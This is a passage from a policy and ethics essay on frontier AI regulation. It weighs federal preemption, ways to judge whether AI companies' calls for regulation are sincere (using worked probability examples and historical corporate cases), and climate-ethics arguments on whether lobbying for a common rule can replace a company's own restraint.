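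The figures are invented, but they show why preemption matters. A weak state law leaves other states free to go further, and some did. SB 53 required disclosure in 2025, Illinois required audits in 2026, and Massachusetts then considered evaluations every four months. This fits Amodei's claim that SB 53 was a first step, although the accidents of 2026 probably also helped the later proposals. A weak federal law that overrides state laws ends that process, and supporters of a stronger rule must then get it through Congress.

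Some federal laws would leave more room for later regulation than others. The Great American AI Act would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Three years is a long time in AI, but a ban with an end date at least forces Congress to revisit the subject or let the states act again. A federal agency that can update its rules also leaves room for change. LawAI argued in June that Congress should not pass the Great American AI Act as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

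If Congress had passed Anthropic's draft and it had proved too weak, its broad preemption would have kept states from fixing the main gaps, and the Commerce Department could not have set stricter standards. Amodei now says that federal law should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that Anthropic will support bills or propose amendments depending on how well the bills fit his November principles. Under that approach, even a fairly weak federal law could be a useful start, because states could keep strengthening their own laws.

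## How can outsiders tell a sincere call for regulation from a convenient one?

Amodei's defense of Anthropic's lobbying depends on what the company was trying to achieve, and only a few people inside it know that. Everyone else has to judge from what the company said, what it did when a law came close to passing, and what it gave up with each choice.

### Two opposite suspicions

Some critics suspect that an AI company calling for regulation doesn't want any. The call makes the company look responsible, and the company can still oppose every actual bill as the wrong one. Other critics suspect that the company does want regulation, because the rules would hurt its rivals more.

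The economist George Stigler made the idea of self-serving regulation famous in 1971, when he argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." People now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that his article never used the phrase. According to an essay in ProMarket, Stigler overstated his case. Many industries have fought the rules they ended up with. But rules can favor big companies. Safety paperwork that costs $10 million a year takes 0.1 percent of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion and 20 percent at one that earns $50 million.

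A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if its rivals' costs rise more. *Enemy of my enemy when firms support climate change regulation* explains some corporate support for climate laws this way, since the laws shift market share toward firms that can adapt cheaply. Vormedal and Meckling (2023), in *How foes become allies*, give an older example. Large English textile producers came to support the Factory Act of 1833, which restricted child labor, as they switched from water mills to steam power. Their smaller, water-powered competitors still relied on children.

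In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, described alliances of "bootleggers and Baptists." Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. A single AI company can include both kinds of supporter. Its safety researchers may want a testing law because they fear a catastrophe, while its investors may want it because a weaker rival would struggle to comply. The company's sincerity then depends partly on which group prevails when they disagree.

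David Sacks voiced the second suspicion when he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and said it was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Reid Hoffman, another technology investor, defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

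Accusations of capture can be self-serving too. *Reverse regulatory capture* takes its title from the tactic of alleging capture in order to oppose regulation. Sacks and Marc Andreessen are both venture capitalists. Andreessen applied Yandle's phrase to AI executives in 2023, and his firm later helped fund the campaign against state AI laws. Their interests are a reason to check the accusation against what Anthropic does, though they don't make it false.

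The two suspicions predict different conduct, and neither predicts the conduct one would expect from a company that wants a rule to bind everyone, including itself.

| Situation | Company that wants no rule | Company that wants to hurt rivals | Company that wants a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation in general | Favors it | Favors it | Favors it |
| Strict bill with no chance of passing | May favor it | Favors it if rivals would pay more | Favors it |
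| Strict bill that could pass and costs rivals more | Opposes or weakens it | Favors it | Favors it |
| Strict bill that could pass and costs the company at least as much | Opposes or weakens it | Opposes or weakens it | Favors it, perhaps after repairs |
| Weak bill that would block stricter ones | Favors it | Indifferent, unless it burdens rivals | Asks for room to tighten it |
| Enforcement after a law passes | Wants little | Wants it for others | Wants it for everyone |

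A bill best tests a company's sincerity when it is strict, has a real chance of passing, and would burden the company at least as much as its rivals. SB 53 was a poor test of Anthropic because it mostly required what the company already did. A law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research would be a better test, since Anthropic has set itself a wait of only 14 days.

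Critics should also decide in advance what would change their minds. Someone who treats support for a strict bill as regulatory capture and opposition to the same bill as hypocrisy will think badly of the company whatever it does.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. Cheap talk can still be useful when the speaker has no reason to mislead, as when a driver tells a friend which exit to take. But nearly every AI company benefits from sounding responsible, so outsiders can't learn much from a general call for regulation.

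A costly signal is an act that is easier for a sincere party than for an insincere one. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence used education as an example. Even if a degree taught nothing useful, it could help employers identify able students as long as those students found it easier to earn, because other students would not think it worth the effort.

Supporting a bill can work in the same way. In the two-company game described earlier, an effective law raises a company's score from 2 to 3 if the company would rather everyone slowed down, and lowers it from 3.5 to 3 if the company expects to win the race. Suppose that looking responsible adds 0.2 points to either company's score. If the likely winner's support would raise a bill's chance of passing by 60 percentage points, giving it would lower the company's expected score by 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 it would gain, so it stays away.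 If its support would raise the chance by only 2 percentage points, the expected loss is 0.01, and the company benefits from supporting a bill it would rather see fail.

A company risks little by supporting a strict bill that is hopeless or certain to pass, so its support is weak evidence of sincerity. Support is better evidence when it might decide whether the bill passes, because an insincere company would then risk helping to enact rules it doesn't want.

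Even when a company makes sacrifices for a law, this may show only that it wants the law, not why. In 2009 Congress was considering cap-and-trade, a system in which companies buy and sell a limited number of permits to emit greenhouse gases. Vormedal and Meckling recount that two electric utilities, Exelon and PG&E, left the US Chamber of Commerce over its opposition to such rules. PG&E had also spent over $27 million on lobbying the year before. Both companies clearly wanted the rules. But more than 90 percent of Exelon's generation was nuclear, and the company expected net gains from the system equal to 36 percent of its operating income.

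Anthropic's $20 million donation to a group that supports AI safeguards could likewise be sincere or convenient. It suggests that the company wants some rules, but a company seeking rules that suit it would also have reason to donate.

### A worked example

This invented example shows how much an observer could learn from different acts. It has 1,000 sincere companies, which want a binding rule on everyone including themselves, and 1,000 insincere ones. Among the sincere companies, 90 percent make a general call for regulation, as do 80 percent of the insincere ones. When a particular binding bill comes up, 60 percent of the sincere companies and 10 percent of the insincere ones support it, and the rest oppose it.

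| What the observer has seen | Sincere companies that fit | Insincere companies that fit | Chance that the company is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| A general call | 900 | 800 | 53% |
| A call, then opposition to the bill | 360 | 720 | 33% |
| A call, then opposition to this bill and another like it | 144 | 648 | 18% |
| A call, then support for the bill | 540 | 80 | 87% |

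A general call for regulation hardly changes the odds that a company is sincere, because sincere and insincere companies both usually make one. Opposition to one bill lowers the chance of sincerity to 33 percent. Support for the bill is much stronger evidence of sincerity, since only one insincere company in ten gives it.

A company's opposition to one bill proves little about its sincerity, because a sincere company may oppose a bill for several reasons. The bill may be bad. The company may also hide its support to win changes, which Broockman (2012), in *The "Problem of Preferences"*, includes among the common reasons why political actors misstate what they want. Business allies can pressure it to oppose the bill, too. *Breaking ranks business fragmentation over climate policy reforms* describes "strategic opposition," in which the dynamics inside a business coalition lead a firm to oppose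 an environmental policy.

The fall to 18 percent also assumes that a sincere company that opposed one bill is no more likely than other sincere companies to oppose the next. This is often false. A company that sincerely thinks only the federal government should regulate AI will oppose a California bill and then a New York bill for the same reason, so an observer learns almost nothing from the second case. If 80 percent of the sincere companies that opposed the first bill would also oppose the second, along with 95 percent of the insincere ones, the chance that the company is sincere falls only from 33 percent to 30 percent.

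A better second test is whether the company supports a proposal that avoids its stated objection. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 mainly because it wanted federal rules, so its attitude to strict federal rules is better evidence of its sincerity than its attitude to another state's bill. Altman's remark in 2025 that a heavy-handed federal approval process would be "disastrous" therefore counts somewhat against the company, even allowing for the loaded question he was asked.

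People who agree about all of this may still disagree about a company because they started with different opinions of it. A skeptic who thinks only one AI company in ten is sincere would put the chance that this company is sincere at 43 percent, not 87, after hearing the call and seeing the company support the bill.

### Support that appears when a law is coming

Insincere companies are more likely to support a bill if they expect some law to pass whatever they do. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, call the difficulty of interpreting such support the "problem of preferences." The policy a company publicly supports may be the one it really wants, or the best it thinks it can get when it has little political power.

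Businesses sometimes really want a law. Hacker and Pierson cite a 1910 survey by the National Association of Manufacturers in which 95 percent of employers favored automatic compensation for workplace accidents. Most firms were tired of expensive, unpredictable lawsuits, so a compensation law served them too.

Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people, is a more deceptive case. In January 1964, Karl Schlotterbeck of the US Chamber of Commerce told Congress that the elderly did not need government help with medical costs. That November the Democrats won a landslide, which made some kind of program almost certain. By May 1965, Schlotterbeck told Congress that some retired people did have trouble paying for hospital care, and that larger cash benefits were the best answer. Medicare had gained votes in Congress between his two statements, while old people's medical bills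 had changed little.

The manufacturers' association did something similar. After the election it urged its politically powerful members to back a milder Republican plan, and one of its staff wrote in a letter that industry could strongly support parts of it. Broockman found records showing that the association opposed Medicare in any form and backed the milder plan only because it expected something to pass. A scholar who relied on the letter had concluded that business interests might have been behind the program. Broockman recommends comparing what a group says at different times and to different audiences, and checking whether its position changes with a law's chances of passing.

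Meckling (2015), in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, sorts companies' strategies by how a policy would affect them and how much regulatory pressure they face. A company that expects to lose from regulation will oppose it when pressure is low, but when pressure is high it may hedge by supporting a mild rule to avoid a harsher one. Companies that expect to gain tend to support a rule when pressure is high and stay uninvolved when it is low.

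In the late 2000s, Duke Energy and American Electric Power supported cap-and-trade as a hedge once federal regulation began to look inevitable. Duke generated nearly 70 percent of its electricity from coal and American Electric Power 84 percent, and both wanted the government to give them most of their permits free. Jim Rogers, Duke's chief executive, explained that when a parade forms in Washington you can "jump in front of the parade and pretend it's yours." The cap-and-trade bill failed in the Senate. When the Obama administration later tried to cut power plants' emissions by regulation, American Electric Power complained that the plan was "too much too soon."

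In the worked example, suppose the bill is bound to pass, so 90 percent of sincere companies and 60 percent of insincere ones support it. Support then raises the chance that a company is sincere from 53 percent to only 63 percent.

Vormedal and Meckling call a company's support for a law sincere if the law serves the company's material interests, and strategic if it doesn't. This is an unusual use of "sincere", since a company that backed a costly law purely out of conscience would count as strategic. Their test is good at predicting whether support will last, but it can't detect moral concern. It also suggests that profiting from a law is no evidence of bad faith. A company caught in a race would profit from a rule that bound all its competitors too, which is one reason to believe the company when it asks for such a rule.

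The AI companies' positions over time provide mixed evidence. Altman proposed a licensing agency in 2023, when senators seemed eager to regulate, and rejected heavy-handed approval in 2025, when the government was hostile to regulation. This shift could reflect hedging or an honest change of mind. Anthropic fought the proposed moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, which would be strange if it only followed political pressure. But it made its strictest requests in the second half of 2026, as the political climate was becoming more favorable, and the bill it showed to congressional offices that autumn was weaker than its public position.

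### Four companies that asked for rules

In January 2009, ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, publicly backed a carbon tax. The incoming Obama administration wanted cap-and-trade instead. Unearthed's *Inside Exxon's playbook*, an undercover investigation, argues that Exxon supported the tax as part of its strategy for opposing cap-and-trade. In 2013, after the cap-and-trade bill had failed, Tillerson said he would not support introducing a carbon tax at that time.

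Exxon returned to the idea in 2017, when it endorsed the Climate Leadership Council's carbon tax plan. It later pledged $1 million over two years to promote the plan, according to the Washington Examiner's *Exxon Mobil's Erik Oswald looks to prove credibility on carbon tax support*. In May 2021, when the United States still had no carbon tax, reporters posing as recruiters recorded Keith McCoy, a senior Exxon lobbyist. He told them that the tax gave the company a "talking point" and said, "Carbon tax is not going to happen." Exxon's chief executive, Darren Woods, apologized and said the remarks did not reflect the company's positions, as Axios reported in *Exxon lobbyists' unfiltered climate remarks caught on video by Greenpeace* (2021). The council suspended Exxon's membership.

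Exxon's support may have been more than cover, despite the recording. McCoy was talking to people he took for recruiters, and may have wanted to sound shrewd. William Eacho, a carbon tax advocate, told HuffPost that the remarks did not change the fact that Exxon supported carbon pricing. Vormedal and Meckling also judge the support partly sincere, as they define the term. Exxon was producing more natural gas and less oil than before, and a tax of $40 a ton would have driven coal, which competes with gas, out of power generation while adding only about 35 cents to a gallon of gasoline.

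So Exxon may have both stood to gain from the tax and expected it never to happen. Its spending suggests that the tax was not a high priority. Its pledge came to $500,000 a year, while it spent $29 million on lobbying in 2009, when it was opposing cap-and-trade.

Philip Morris fits the capture story better. The company and other tobacco firms fought the Food and Drug Administration's attempt to regulate cigarettes, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2000. Philip Morris then changed sides and backed a law, signed by Obama in June 2009, that gave the agency that power. Its main competitors opposed the law. Critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act," after the company's dominant brand, because advertising restrictions make it harder for other brands to win customers from the leader. Yet leading public health groups also supported the law, and it did bind Philip Morris. The law banned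 most flavored cigarettes and gave the agency power over new products, though it did not let the agency ban all cigarettes.

DuPont was the largest maker of CFCs, ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In the 1970s it promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health, and then argued for years that the evidence wasn't good enough. It announced its support for international limits in September 1986. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts in CFC production. In early 1988 three senators asked DuPont to keep its old promise, and it refused. A few weeks later, after a major new scientific report, it said it would phase the chemicals out.

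The treaty helped DuPont commercially by creating a market for substitutes that cost more than CFCs and that DuPont was well placed to make. It also worked, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. DuPont's old promise was useful too, because it named a condition and a consequence, so the senators could point to it and ask why the company had not acted. A general call for "sensible regulation" names neither, so nobody can use it to challenge a company in the same way.

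Mark Zuckerberg called for new internet rules in March 2019, covering harmful content, elections, privacy and the right to move one's data between services. In 2021 he suggested that Congress protect platforms from lawsuits over users' posts only if they had adequate systems for removing illegal material. Facebook already had such systems, while a small competitor might have had to build them. Congress did not adopt his proposal, so Facebook got credit for making it but never had to comply with it.

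Famous cases like these are a biased sample, because a company that quietly supports a sensible law rarely makes the news. Still, DuPont and Philip Morris each backed a specific measure that then took effect and constrained them, while Exxon and Facebook could praise rules they had little reason to expect soon.

### Research on AI companies

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society about industry influence on American AI policy. They contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most interviewees worried that companies would bring about weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. The interviews support the suspicion that companies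 want no rules more than they support Sacks's charge.

One of the two doubters reasoned that AI developers had little market to protect because they had not yet commercialized their products successfully, but that argument is now out of date. The other said that worrying about regulatory barriers to entry makes no sense when the billion-dollar cost of training a model already keeps small firms out. This is still a good reply to the claim that frontier rules are meant to crush startups, but it doesn't apply to rivals of similar size. A former congressional staffer in the study suggested that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they avoid new compliance costs while their competitors have to catch up. Karpf has made much the same complaint about Anthropic.

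Wei and colleagues also report that many companies that favor AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. By Broockman's test that is a bad sign, though it describes the industry in general and can't be held against any particular company. Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. That claim would have been hard to support in early 2024, because there were hardly any rules to capture.

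*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also casts doubt on the idea that AI companies want rules as a barrier against competitors. It argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for such barriers in recent decades, and that large ones have more often exploited existing rules. But *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and legislators depend on those companies for expertise. These claims are compatible, because a company that never set out to write the rules may still shape them through the advice it gives legislators.

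Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles, 25 from a collection that researchers had compiled on the subject and 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. They counted 249 instances of 27 tactics, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and playing down risks. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 percent of the articles.

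The study is a useful catalog of what companies do, but it doesn't measure how often they succeed, as the researchers acknowledge. The results also depend heavily on the source of the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the researchers' collection but only 3 percent of those from Reuters. The tactics were also hard to identify. Two people read each article separately, and before discussing their answers, they had chosen exactly the same tactics for only 21 of the 100 articles and had no tactic in common for 35. One of the 27 tactics is "ethics washing," or posing as a guardian of safety without meaningful action, and a reader must already have decided whether the company is sincere to apply that label.

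### Does motive matter if the law is good?

A legislator could reasonably say that the companies' sincerity doesn't matter. If a testing law would prevent a catastrophe, Congress should pass it whether the companies that support it are motivated by fear, greed or both. Children in English factories were better off after the Factory Act of 1833, whatever the owners of steam-powered mills had wanted.

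Medicare provides an even better example. Congressman John Byrnes wrote the milder Republican plan to give his party an alternative to point to. He did not think it was justified as policy, and he expected it to fail. But Wilbur Mills, who chaired the committee, unexpectedly added it to the administration's bill. It became Medicare Part B, which helps patients pay for doctors' visits even though Byrnes did not believe in the plan.

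The objection is right about how to judge a finished law. But legislators usually have to decide how far to trust a company well before that, while the company is telling them which tests are practical and which thresholds make sense. If they suspect that it wants no rule, they should look for missing penalties and long delays. If they suspect that it wants to hurt rivals, they should check who would struggle most to meet the requirements. Either way, the law may still be worth passing. The economist Sam Peltzman accepts that some rules improve health or safety on balance while also favoring big companies (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). Proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large firms can afford it more easily than small ones. Similarly, the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer but led many smaller banks to exit.

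A company's motive also helps predict what it will do next. Vormedal and Meckling warn that strategic support may quickly turn back into opposition when the political environment changes. An AI law would need companies' cooperation for years, through rulemaking, court challenges and attempts at repeal. A company that supported the law only to avoid something worse would have little reason to defend it once that threat had passed.

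Legislators can test a company's call for regulation before the company reveals its motives. McCoy described Exxon's support for a carbon tax as a way of telling members of Congress to "put up or shut up." Congress can make the same demand of a company by writing its request into a bill, with deadlines and penalties, and bringing it to a vote. The company would then have to support the bill or explain in public why it no longer wants what it asked for.

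## Can pressing for a common rule take the place of restraint?

Suppose a company passes that test. It lobbies hard for a strict bill that would bind it as tightly as its rivals, while building AI as fast as they do. Some philosophers would say the company does nothing wrong by racing while it waits, provided it really is working for the law. They developed this argument for climate change, where the question was whether someone who campaigns for limits on emissions must also give up driving for fun.

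The argument is fairly convincing about drivers but much less so about frontier developers, largely because there are hundreds of millions of drivers and only a few frontier developers.

### The case for working on the rule

A company that races while sincerely wanting a common rule could claim to be in a position Thomas Hobbes described in *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes argued that people without a government live in a state of war, in which each has a right to do whatever he likes. He thought a person should be willing to give up this right, but only "when others are so too." If the others refuse, he has no reason to give it up alone, "for that were to expose himself to prey." But Hobbes held that he must still seek peace, and must want the rules of peace to take effect even while it is too dangerous to follow them.

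Baylor Johnson worked out the argument in *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons* (2003). A commons is a resource that many people share and can use up, such as a pasture. A herder who adds a sheep gets all of its wool and meat, while everyone shares the damage to the grass. If she takes one sheep off a pasture that holds 1,000, she loses all of its wool and meat and gets about a thousandth of the benefit to the grass. So the herders keep adding sheep until they ruin the pasture, a pattern Garrett Hardin named the tragedy of the commons in 1968.

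Many people think that each herder should cut her herd to a size that the pasture could support if everyone did the same, whatever the others actually do. Johnson disagrees. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. No single herder has enough sheep to harm the pasture. Only the total does harm.
2. So a herder's only reason to cut her herd is to help save the pasture.
3. Cutting it alone has no reasonable chance of doing so, because few others will follow, and those who don't can graze the grass she has spared.
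4. Nobody has a duty to make a large sacrifice that achieves nothing.
5. So she has no duty to cut her herd alone.
6. But she does have a duty to promote the common good, and an agreement with rules, monitoring and penalties could save the pasture.
7. So she must work for an agreement, and keep to it once it exists, even if she suspects that some others are cheating.

Johnson mostly uses "agreement" to mean a law or a treaty. Johnson thinks organizing for one is more promising than cutting back alone, but accepts that each herder will be tempted to leave the work to somebody else. If a herder spares some grass, another herder's sheep can eat it, but other herders cannot take the results of her organizing in the same way. Organizing also lets her warn the others, bargain with them and propose penalties for cheats, while a herder who only removes sheep has to hope that somebody notices.

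In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) surveyed the moral principles that might oblige individuals to cut their greenhouse gas emissions and concluded that none of them does. His example is a Sunday drive for fun in a car that burns a lot of gas, which he compares to pouring a quart of water into a river that is going to flood anyway. He argues that the government ought to repair an unsafe bridge and citizens ought to press it to do so, but they don't have to fill the cracks themselves. Likewise, someone who thinks the government should raise the gas tax need not mail it a check for the difference. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks it better to enjoy the drive while campaigning to make such drives illegal than to stay home and think that is enough.

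A frontier developer could easily adapt this argument. It could say that a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals while the race goes on, so its effort is better spent on getting a law. Johnson himself thinks we can't expect companies to take on costly environmental measures voluntarily, because the competitive disadvantage might threaten their survival.

The principle behind all this is hard to reject entirely. Budolfson, another philosopher who writes on climate ethics, defends a version of it, on which nobody has to make a sacrifice that she knows would be futile. But he also argues against Sinnott-Armstrong's views on climate change, so one can accept the principle without accepting everything people build on it. A company will usually find it easier to show that slowing down is a sacrifice than to show that it is futile.

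### Practicing what one preaches

In a 2010 reply to Johnson and Sinnott-Armstrong, Marion Hourdequin accepted that people must work for a political solution to climate change, but argued that anyone committed to this should also cut their own emissions, as a matter of integrity. Hedberg (2018), in *Climate Change, Moral Integrity, and Obligations to Reduce Individual Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, quotes her as finding it "odd and morally problematic" for climate activists to be careless about their own emissions. He compares such an activist to a plantation owner who campaigns against slavery while keeping slaves.

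That comparison is powerful largely because the plantation owner wrongs particular people every day, whatever other owners do, and this has little to do with integrity. Someone who wants a higher gas tax but doesn't pay it voluntarily wrongs nobody, and few of us would call her a hypocrite. Hedberg wants the appeal to integrity to work even if one person's emissions do no harm, yet his example gets much of its force from a very great harm. So before we can say that a company lacks integrity because it races while calling for a rule to slow the race, we need to know whether its racing wrongs anyone. If it doesn't, the company is no more inconsistent in declining to follow the rule alone than the person who wants a higher tax and doesn't pay it voluntarily.

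The argument from integrity still applies to waste. Hourdequin mainly objected to frivolous emissions, and in an interview with Marshall, *Environmental Ethics and Confucius*, she warned against using integrity to attack people who drive a sick child home from school. She added that cutting back is especially relevant for people who are relatively rich and consume more than they need. A developer might need to release a competitive model to stay in business. It is harder to see why it would need to cut its safety testing short to launch a week before a rival, and a company that does so while warning about the race deserves to be called hypocritical.

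Hedberg also makes an exception for people who are already doing everything anyone could reasonably expect of them. He allows Al Gore to fly to give talks about climate change, because the talks might eventually cut emissions by much more than the flights add. Amodei defends Anthropic's place near the front of the race similarly, arguing that a careful leader draws the whole industry toward safer practice. But Gore's flights added almost nothing to global emissions, while a leading developer's models are a large part of the race. The developer's good influence therefore has to be very large to make up for the speed it adds.

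Hourdequin's other reply, in *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility* (2011), is that cutting back on one's own can communicate something to others and can even change the structure of the problem. People who see a politician campaign for the environment and live lavishly, for example, may doubt that he means it. Collective action is very difficult among people who behave as game theory traditionally assumes, but much easier among people who are inclined to cooperate and trust others to do the same. Moral norms of restraint help people become cooperative and trusting in this way.

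Johnson had already granted part of this in 2003. He wrote that a campaigner may have to cut back to convince others that she is sincere and that her proposal is workable, and that people who try a new way of living can discover its problems. In *The Possibility of a Joint Communiqué* (2011), his reply to Hourdequin, he went further and agreed that individuals have an obligation to reduce their emissions. But he still denied that they must reduce them to the level that would be sustainable if everyone did the same. He held that they must make limited reductions that serve their main duty, which is to organize and support schemes under which everybody cuts back.

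By 2011, the philosopher who had made the best case for advocacy instead of restraint thought that people owed some of both. The main remaining dispute was how much one party's restraint encourages others. One driver's restraint probably has very little effect on other drivers, since hardly anyone knows how much a stranger drives, but frontier developers watch each other closely. In the two-company game described earlier, a rival in a true prisoner's dilemma races whatever the other company does. But if the danger is high enough that each company would slow down if it trusted the other to do the same, visible restraint could create some of that trust. Hassabis's remark that he would probably favor a pause if every competitor paused suggests that at least one rival might respond, though the remark doesn't commit him to anything.

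Restraint can also persuade legislators. Companies often call a proposed rule impractical, and that is harder to believe when one company already follows a milder version of it, as Anthropic does with its 14-day wait.

### Acting as if the rule existed

Elizabeth Cripps asks what a person should do when people together have a duty to organize against climate change and are failing to do it. The person could act as though a fair scheme were already in place, for instance by cutting her emissions to her share under it, which Cripps calls a mimicking duty. She could instead try to bring the scheme about, which is a promotional duty, or help the victims directly. Cripps concludes that promoting collective action comes first, because it is more effective, efficient and fair, and that direct help should supplement it. Mimicking can be a necessary part of promotion, since many people would regard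 a campaigner who didn't cut back as a hypocrite, but it shouldn't take priority when the two conflict.

For a frontier developer, mimicking would mean obeying the speed limit it wants before it becomes law. Promotion would mean lobbying for that limit. Direct help might mean repairing software that its models could attack, or paying for safety research that every company can use. A developer that only lobbied would therefore fall short even on Cripps's view, which is fairly favorable to lobbying.

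Mimicking and promotion conflict less often for a company than for an individual activist. An activist who rearranges her life to avoid driving has less time to campaign. A company has different people for the two jobs, so its lobbyists can work on a bill while its engineers run a longer safety test. The duties conflict only if slowing down would make the company lose the money or standing that its lobbying depends on. Stopping altogether could do that, but a modest delay probably wouldn't.

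Fairness gives a company a better defense. Cripps discusses Liam Murphy's principle that a person's fair share does not grow because other people fail to do theirs. In the two-company game, slowing down scores 3 when the rival slows too and only 1 when it doesn't. A company could say that it will accept the sacrifice a common rule would demand, but not the much bigger one of slowing alone. This seems a reasonable limit on how much a company must give up, but it doesn't show that the company may give up nothing. Cripps herself does not accept that people's duties stop at what they would owe under a fair scheme. She would not ask anyone to abandon her family for the climate, but thinks that others might reasonably blame her for not giving up her cappuccinos to support the cause. *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms* uses Cripps's own account to argue that individuals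 do have a duty to reduce their emissions.

Johnson bases the duty to advocate for a collective solution on a general duty to promote the common good, and admits that nobody can specify how much time and effort this requires. A company could therefore discharge it with an essay and a few meetings. Kahn, in *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm*, agrees that commons users must seek a collective solution but adds another ground for it. People must take reasonable precautions against harming others, so those who would otherwise contribute to an aggregative harm must try to establish a collective solution. On this view, a developer that lobbies for a limit on the speed of AI development is taking a required precaution against the effects of its own business, and it has to do more the faster it races.

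Iris Marion Young comes closest to saying that advocacy is the right way for a company to meet its responsibility. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), she considers sweatshops, where workers make clothes for brands that may never have dealt with their employer. The department store chain J.C. Penney, for example, had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Factory owners say they can't raise wages or improve ventilation because competitors would undercut them. Governments can solve that problem by enforcing the same labor standards on every employer. AI companies also say that competition limits what they can do alone, and they too ask for rules that bind everyone.

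Young argues that everyone who contributes to an unjust system, including shoppers, shares responsibility for changing it, and that they can discharge this responsibility only through collective action. One shopper's boycott will not change how sweatshops operate. Responsibility isn't equal, and one important factor is how much power someone has to influence the system. She also doesn't think shared responsibility replaces ordinary blame. Managers who harass workers or put output above workers' health are still to blame, however fierce the competition.

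Young has some sympathy for small subcontractors that are barely solvent and have little power. A leading AI company looks more like one of the big brands, which can influence the whole industry and usually make large profits. It is also like the factory owner, because it builds the dangerous product itself. So Young's theory supports the developers' view that they need a common rule, but it also gives them more responsibility than almost anyone else and leaves them open to blame for what they do until that rule exists.

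### A pasture with five herders

Johnson's argument depends on the claim that one user's restraint makes no real difference. Suppose five companies each do 20 percent of the world's frontier AI work, and one of them stops. Its rivals replace half of its work by hiring some of its researchers, renting its computers and taking over its customers. Total effort still falls by 10 percent. By comparison, if a herder removes one sheep from a pasture of 1,000 and her neighbors' sheep eat half of what it would have eaten, grazing falls by 0.05 percent.

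If progress is proportional to effort, work that would have taken 18 months now takes 20. Safety researchers can use those two months, although the delay won't end the race and a defender of the company could still call the sacrifice futile because it only postpones the disaster. Amodei hoped that a coordinated slowdown would gain a year or two, so one company alone would have supplied between a twelfth and a sixth of that. If two extra months of safety work lowered by one percentage point the chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people, it would save ten million lives on average.

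Rivals might replace more than half of the work a company gives up, or they might replace none of it and cut back their own work too. A rival can take the chips and customers a company leaves behind, just as one herder's animals can eat the grass that another's leave on a commons. Johnson notes that not every commons works like this. When one person cuts her carbon emissions, nobody else has a reason to emit more. In an AI race, a company that slows down also takes some pressure off its rivals. In Gan's model of three labs, described earlier, the other two slowed down when one did. How much rivals would replace is uncertain, but a company can't assume they would replace everything.

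Johnson says his argument does not cover unusual cases in which one user takes enough to damage the commons whatever the others do. Frontier developers may be such a case. Sheep ruin a pasture only by their total number, but one model that escapes control, or helps a terrorist make a biological weapon, could cause a disaster on its own. Johnson distinguishes his herder from a murderer, who must not kill even though other murderers will carry on, because every murder has its own victim. A developer whose model is too dangerous to release is in the murderer's position, at least to the extent that the danger comes from that model alone. The commons argument might excuse the developer for speeding up the race, but not for releasing that model.

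Sinnott-Armstrong's version has a similar difficulty. He accepts that people can cause harm even when their help isn't needed, as when a sixth person joins five who are pushing an occupied car off a cliff and three would be enough. His explanation is that the sixth person intends the harm and is doing something unusual, while a Sunday driver intends no harm and is doing something ordinary. A frontier developer doesn't intend a catastrophe either, but very few organizations can do what it does, so it can't excuse its conduct as ordinary.

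People who make this argument usually want to shift the burden from individuals to institutions. Godoy (2017), in *What's the Harm in Climate Change?*, describes the popular argument that only states and other powerful collective agents must act on climate change. A company with thousands of employees and enough computing power to train a frontier model is such an agent, so it would be odd if this argument excused it from a duty to act.

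The claim of negligible effect would also count against political action. If one driver's emissions don't matter because she is one among millions, the same seems true of her vote and her letter to Congress. Johnson has a partial answer, which is that nobody can use up the results of the driver's campaigning. A leading AI company doesn't need that answer, because its lobbying can plainly affect whether a bill passes. But it has that influence because it is one of the few companies that matter in the race, so its restraint should matter too.

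### Who profits and who takes the risk

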